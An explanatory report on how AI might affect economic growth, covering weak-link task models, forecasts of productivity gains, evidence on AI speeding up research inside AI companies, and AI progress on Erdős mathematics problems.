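Electricity and computers took over much of the work that people used to do, but people still had to do the rest. AI may likewise take over most tasks in production and research but leave a few that it does badly. If output can't grow without those few, they limit how much automating the other tasks can add to growth. Economists call such tasks weak links.

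### Why free software might add only 2%

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if software became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by only about 2%. Similarly, if a delivery round takes 100 minutes, 2 of them on a motorway, cutting the motorway time to zero would still leave a 98-minute round, and the driver could fit in only about 2% more rounds.

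The result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the relative use of two tasks for each 1% change in their relative cost. If it is 0, firms need the tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, and free software adds nothing. If it is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, and a single free task would make output infinite. Below 1, the formula is

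output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that people now pay for the tasks that become free, and σ is the elasticity. The delivery round corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The last column uses half of all wages, or a third of GDP, as a rough stand-in for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer.

| Elasticity | Gain in GDP from free software | Gain in GDP from free cognitive work |
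|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Most of the estimates they cite for how easily machines replace workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks should be lower because these estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. They also point out that the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has become vastly cheaper. If computing power could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a larger share of their budgets on it. However, the share rose in the late 1990s, when computing power was also getting cheaper, so falling prices don't always reduce it.

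The formula keeps the amount of work on every other task unchanged, so it applies only if displaced workers do nothing. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, free cognitive work would raise GDP by about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3, rather than 19%. Whether workers move also matters for Erdil and Besiroglu's example, in which people keep 10% of tasks and output rises 100-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises that much if every worker moves into the 10%, but only tenfold if nobody does.

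Making today's software free also wouldn't make it able to do an accountant's or a chemist's job. Current spending on software is only 2% of the economy, whereas machine minds would take over work in the other 98%.

### How automation can leave growth steady

In 2018, Aghion, Jones and Jones used weak links to explain how a century of automation could have left growth at about 2% a year. In one version of their model, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output. But the things machines make become cheap and account for a shrinking share of spending, so further progress in making them matters less. Tractors and fertiliser, for example, have made food so cheap that doubling farm productivity again would hardly change the GDP of a rich country. The two effects can balance, keeping growth constant.

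The balance ends when no human tasks are left. If machines did all the work of producing goods while technology improved at a steady rate, growth would keep speeding up, though output would stay finite at every date. If machines also did all the research, output could reach infinity at a finite date.

Even a small amount of work that still needs people could prevent this, and some of that work may be in research itself. Jones points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

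### Using a chatbot to date past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. In their model, a firm replaces workers with machines when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do. A firm that replaced its clerks with an early computer might have saved nothing in the first year, but it benefited as computers improved.

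To apply the model to history, the researchers needed to know when machines took over each task, which official statistics don't record. They used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that looks up sources and writes reports, instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

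Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with data on output, wages and capital, and calculate that machines' productivity on automated tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity on the tasks they kept. They estimate that if machines had improved just as quickly but taken over no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth in private business would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have kept improving at the same third of tasks, while the other two thirds, still done by people, held back output.

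The 87% estimate depends heavily on the chatbot's answers. If automation went half as fast as the chatbot estimated, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that freezing automation would have reduced growth by more than a few percent. The elasticity matters less. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is at least 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean that productivity had fallen.

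The result has also changed between versions. In February 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that automation contributed around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They call the March figures preliminary and plan to repeat the chatbot exercise many times to estimate its margin of error.

### Growth of 2.5%, or infinity by 2060

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which research uses the same mix of people and machines as everything else. The idea production function has a λ of 1 and a φ of −2. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The simulations start in 2020 and differ mainly in how quickly machines improve.

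| | Automation continues as in the past | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite before 2060 |
| Strength of feedback (F) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

F measures how strongly ideas and output reinforce each other. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even with a constant population. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

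F × n ÷ (1 − F)

where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that n is 1%, so even the slower simulation heads towards growth of 19% a year, though it takes a very long time to get there. That figure is fragile because F is so close to 1. With an F of 0.9, the final rate would be 9%. With a constant population, growth would eventually fall to zero, so an economy that still needs some human labour would also still need a growing number of people.

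Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. Yet if automation continues at its past pace, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so economists could hardly tell from this century's growth figures which one the economy was heading for.

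The 2060 date also needs some adjustment. The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth about twice as fast as the American trend. If the economy only now began to behave like the computer industry, the same forty-year process would end in about 2066. It is also unclear why nursing or construction would start to improve as quickly as computers did.

The simulation results have changed since March. In slides for a talk in May, Jones showed growth reaching 13% in the faster simulation, up from 10%. There also seems to be a later version of the paper that uses an elasticity of 0.2. Judging by Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones used similar assumptions in an article that summer. In the article, free cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs and raises GDP by 19%, which matches the formula's result with an elasticity of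 0.2. Jones still concludes that growth could explode, but slowly.

### Whether the last tasks will take decades

Jones and Tonetti's critics do not deny that output can be held back by a task machines cannot yet do, but they doubt that people will remain the only ones able to do such tasks for long.

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines on all tasks at once, whereas real inventors would have strong reasons to focus on the tasks that hold back everything else. The reward for automating these tasks rises as other tasks become cheap, but firms have long had this incentive, and it has not always brought quick results. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still far from replacing human drivers more than 20 years after the American military's 2005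 robot car race.

Coey points out that the model treats all ideas alike, so it leaves out a loop in which AI research improves AI. He also doubts that λ and φ will stay constant, since AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. This objection is more serious because F is close to 1 in the slower simulation. If AI raised φ from −2 to −1, F would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode even if nothing else changed.

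Counting AI systems as digital workers, as he suggests, would matter only if they could do tasks that other machines can't. Machines in the model can already replace people completely on any task they can do.

Peter McCluskey heard Jones speak and replied on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people may keep some work, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, so he expects machines to outperform people by then at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Other things, such as energy, would then limit growth instead of the difficulty of replacing human labour.

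This would be a sharp break with the past. At 1.7% a year, the share of tasks left to people halves about every 41 years, so it would fall from 19% in 2023 to just under 10% in the mid-2060s. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 17 years to halve. McCluskey objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can apply what it learns on one task to another.

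McCluskey's main evidence for a break comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR mostly tests software work, so its results are good evidence about computer work but weak evidence about physical work such as wiring a building. His forecast therefore depends mainly on robots, whose progress he has to infer from a few early systems.

According to *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in Epoch AI's GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over 30% of people's remaining tasks about every 21 years since 1950, but growth has not sped up. Epoch's result must therefore also depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks and how well it does them, not just on the share it automates.

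### Similar formulas, very different forecasts

Forecasts of how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over the next decade differ by a factor of ten, even among economists who use the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two estimates from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. In both, the total TFP gain is the product of four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks for which using it is profitable, the average cost saving, and labour's share of income.

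The table also includes three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Their cost savings are in natural logarithms, so 0.80 means that costs fall by 55%.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
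| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are between 1.07 and 3 times Acemoglu's. These differences multiply, making their estimate about ten times his. None of the inputs is known precisely. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on research, so neither estimate tests whether machine minds would speed up invention.

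Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model in which higher productivity also attracts investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year in 2030, more than seven times the current pace according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and unemployment reaches nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

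Hardly any of the 15% comes from faster invention. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical work still limits the pace of research. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce a singularity and probably understates AI's effect on research, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

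Growth in the extreme scenario is therefore more like a rapid jump in the level of output than a growth rate that keeps rising. If firms used AI on every task it could affect, the total gain in TFP would be 24% under the simple formula, compared with about 14% in 2030. Growth of 15% could not last long after that unless AI reached more tasks or kept reducing costs. Robots might make both possible, but the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

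Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely any of the scenarios is. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, published the scenarios through its own institute. Korinek and Jones both work at Anthropic while on leave from their universities, as Jewish World Review reports, and Jones joined in mid-2026. An AI company may benefit if people expect its products to transform the economy. But the modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and Jones published his work with Tonetti before he joined.

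### What economists expect

People who work in AI often predict much faster growth than economists do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. The economists Alexander Imas, who recently joined Google, and Benjamin Moll answered such predictions in a September 2026 essay, which OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* summarises. They consider double-digit growth in rich countries extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years.

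Economists have also forecast double-digit growth, on the assumption that machines take over all work. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a 2024 simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with good track records and the general public. The median person in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but expected the American economy to grow only 2.5% a year.

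The survey also asked economists and AI experts what would happen if AI progressed extremely rapidly up to 2030. They predicted growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This partly answers Davidson's complaint that an earlier survey of economists had not mentioned advanced AI, because this question did describe such AI and the growth forecasts were still far below double digits.

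Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress on AI tests may therefore change few minds about growth. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth would explode if machines could do every task, and McCluskey accepts that human labour holds back growth until they can. They disagree about whether machines will need a few years or most of a century to learn the last essential tasks. A robot that could rewire an old building more cheaply than an electrician would be better evidence on this than another record score on a software test.

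## AI systems in AI research

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Most of this work happens on computers, where results are quick to check. If machine minds can cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power, it should appear in this industry first.

### How the loop works

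AI that improves AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models it as a loop in which better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, the more capable model does more of the research, and the extra research produces better algorithms. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half as much computing power to train a model to a given standard.

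Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make the next model 2% more capable, that each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort, and that each 1% of effort eventually improves algorithms by 0.5%. The original 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.3%. The next round adds only 0.09%, and the gains soon become negligible. If the product were above 1, each round would bring a larger gain than the last. The elasticities multiply because each link acts on the previous link's output, so one very weak link can offset two strong ones.

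Progress therefore accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is λ ÷ (1 − φ), so this is the growth models' condition applied to software. It splits the effect of technology on research effort into two parts that researchers can try to measure separately.

Even if AI did all the research, the product could stay below 1 because ideas were becoming harder to find, in which case I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would not follow.

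### Why 9% falls short of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many different tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They fill in the condition as follows:

- The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the chips used for experiments.
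- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. Models trained with 2.7 times as much computing power score about 6.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power.
- The effect of capability on research effort is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

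Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, which puts the product of the three elasticities at about 0.56. For the product to be 1, the same 16 points would have had to make the staff almost 12 times as productive.

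Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff are also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of its cost, as one estimate they cite suggests, making staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, and each point is worth about 3%.

But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

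The threshold is no more certain. The highest cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this should have raised the best score by about 25 points a year, but it rose by 14 to 16. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have raised it by about 17 points a year.

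An error in the other direction may matter more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the computing used by agents because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. If total research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

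It is therefore reasonable to guess that the loop is still too weak, a conclusion Cunningham and colleagues present as a rough calculation. They also think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

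reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Each gain leads to a larger one if the number is above 1 and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

This is close to the economic model's condition, but Burtsev also includes the time each cycle takes. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much a company spends. Ord's argument about generation times implies a similar limit.

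In Burtsev's simplest model, more money and more chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI research is amplifying itself. A company's reproduction number could also pass 1 without the company noticing, because the first effects would look like ordinary improvement.

The table lists Burtsev's simulations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and superintelligence means much better performance on those tasks.

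| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The simulations are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24 years to match surveys of experts and chose the values of a to produce different outcomes. They show that weak feedback can bring superintelligence forward by more than 20 years without ever amplifying itself. In every run with a number above 1, the amplification eventually ends because Burtsev assumes research gets much harder near a fixed limit. A new scientific idea could move that limit and start another burst.

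Companies also learn from one another. If each gain at one company leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at a competitor, and vice versa, the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1 and can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Measurements inside a single company could miss the acceleration.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software. This figure does not measure how much faster research goes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the time people need to review the code has become the new bottleneck. The amount of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily make software more useful.

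In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and none of the work reached AL5.

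Claude helped to produce these figures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Even if the ratings are right, the rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in ability, because a small improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

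The share of tasks AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. If each had done as much as one human researcher, progress should have sped up far more than anyone has measured.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

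Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives newer figures from a report OpenAI published on 18 November. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the rise. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

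The amount of machine work grew faster than the success rate. In October the average OpenAI researcher used the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Research productivity, measured as progress per hour of machine work, probably fell steeply, much as Bloom and colleagues found for human researchers.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's public index has risen steadily since 2024, after one clear increase in pace. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Epoch found that growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, but a rate based on two models depends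 heavily on which two are chosen.

Coding agents became widely available only in 2025, so they cannot have caused the change in 2024. A steady rise on this index also represents exponential growth. Each 2.7-fold increase in computing power adds 6.5 points, so a rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to increasing computing power almost ninefold every year, at a constant growth rate.

The best evidence of a newer acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause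 this.

The change in research is larger than it first appears. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues use, larger training runs account for more than half of the index's normal rise. If that part did not speed up, the rest must have become about three times as fast for the whole index to rise 1.9 times as fast.

Before this, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the estimates in Anthropic's recent system cards, the technical reports for new models, were at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The increase to 1.9 comes from including models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no change in the rate.

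Including unreleased models could bias the result if earlier models entered the record only on release, but this could explain only a small part of the acceleration. Counting a model three months early would raise the apparent rate over a year by about a quarter.

The choice of method matters more. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much research.

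METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration as of October. On that estimate, Anthropic would have improved almost 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals as necessary to avoid helping others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much".

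The staff's own estimates are much higher than anything METR measured. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and warned that people are poor judges of such effects. The gap could also be partly real, if people finish their own tasks much faster but then wait for experiments.

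Before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that AI had raised the level of research output but not its rate of growth. The public index still supports him. METR's result is evidence of acceleration at one company, contrary to his view, but it compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether the rate is still rising or has settled at a higher level. Anthropic's computing power, an outside input, also kept growing. The result therefore does not establish that the acceleration could sustain itself.

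### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI companies need chips to test ideas as well as to run models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If machine researchers become plentiful while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may have to wait to test their ideas.

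As with other weak links, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, in this case between researchers and computing power. If that elasticity is 0.5 and researchers account for a third of the cost of research, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise total research effort by only 50%.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that improvements in software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, and able researchers can learn more from each one. In the same year, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used the changing relative cost of staff and computing at leading laboratories to test whether researchers could easily replace computing power. They found that researchers could in one version of their model, but not in a version that allowed for experiments having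 to grow along with the largest models.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, better algorithms ease the bottleneck, but otherwise it returns because each more powerful generation of models needs more expensive experiments.

A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives some support to the pessimists. They found that algorithms had improved training efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that many improvements need large amounts of computing power to be useful. But companies had little reason to look for improvements that work at small scale while their supply of chips was growing quickly. If the supply were fixed, they might direct machine researchers to look for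 such improvements.

In a slower loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. This loop could continue even if the software loop failed, although limited power supplies or local opposition to data centres could slow it. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

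### Data and human judgement

Data could also hold back the loop. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Companies can gain only once from removing poor material from a collection of text. They can keep adding exercises and tests for models to practise on, and AI could help write them, but someone has to know what a good answer looks like.

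Human judgement is the bottleneck researchers mention most. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's report, in which some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking.

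METR gave agents the narrower task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Agents seem good at finding the easy ideas, which would produce a burst of progress that soon fades.

This bottleneck shows signs of weakening. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and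 one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited only people.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reviews published experiments and distinguishes systems that keep improving from systems that become better at improving. Some experiments have produced the second kind in limited settings, but Wen finds that none has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

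### Beyond the AI industry

Success in AI research may not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving algorithms and solving mathematical problems without getting much better at running a hospital or a building site.

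Rapid progress in one industry may not speed up growth in the wider economy. Decades of rapid progress in the chip industry did not make American incomes grow faster. AI's effect on the wider economy also appears small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

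The record of AI research is also only a few years long, so it can't help decide whether population drove growth in the distant past. It is relevant to the machine claim, though a failure would be more informative than a success. AI research suits machine researchers better than most fields do, because its experiments are fast and its results are easy to check. If progress stopped accelerating even here once the supply of chips and staff stopped growing, it would be hard to expect a self-sustaining acceleration in medicine or energy. Continued acceleration would be weaker evidence about those fields, because progress in them would still be limited by the time it takes to run clinical trials and build power stations.

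## AI systems in other sciences and in the economy

For faster AI research to change the pace of history, AI systems must also make discoveries in other fields, and people must put those discoveries to use. Results should appear first in mathematics, because a proof doesn't require a laboratory, customers or a regulator's permission.

### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* treats this as the first AI proof of historical importance. But companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of problems chosen in advance by someone else is a better test.

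Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 of Paul Erdős's mathematics problems, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked ones he thought both important and difficult. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

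GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
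| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Nearly all the money went on 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems.

The test probably understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

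By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. Because he chose the list before the release, the result is better evidence of a sudden gain in ability than results on any problems OpenAI selected itself.

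### What others have checked

The October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says that almost every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

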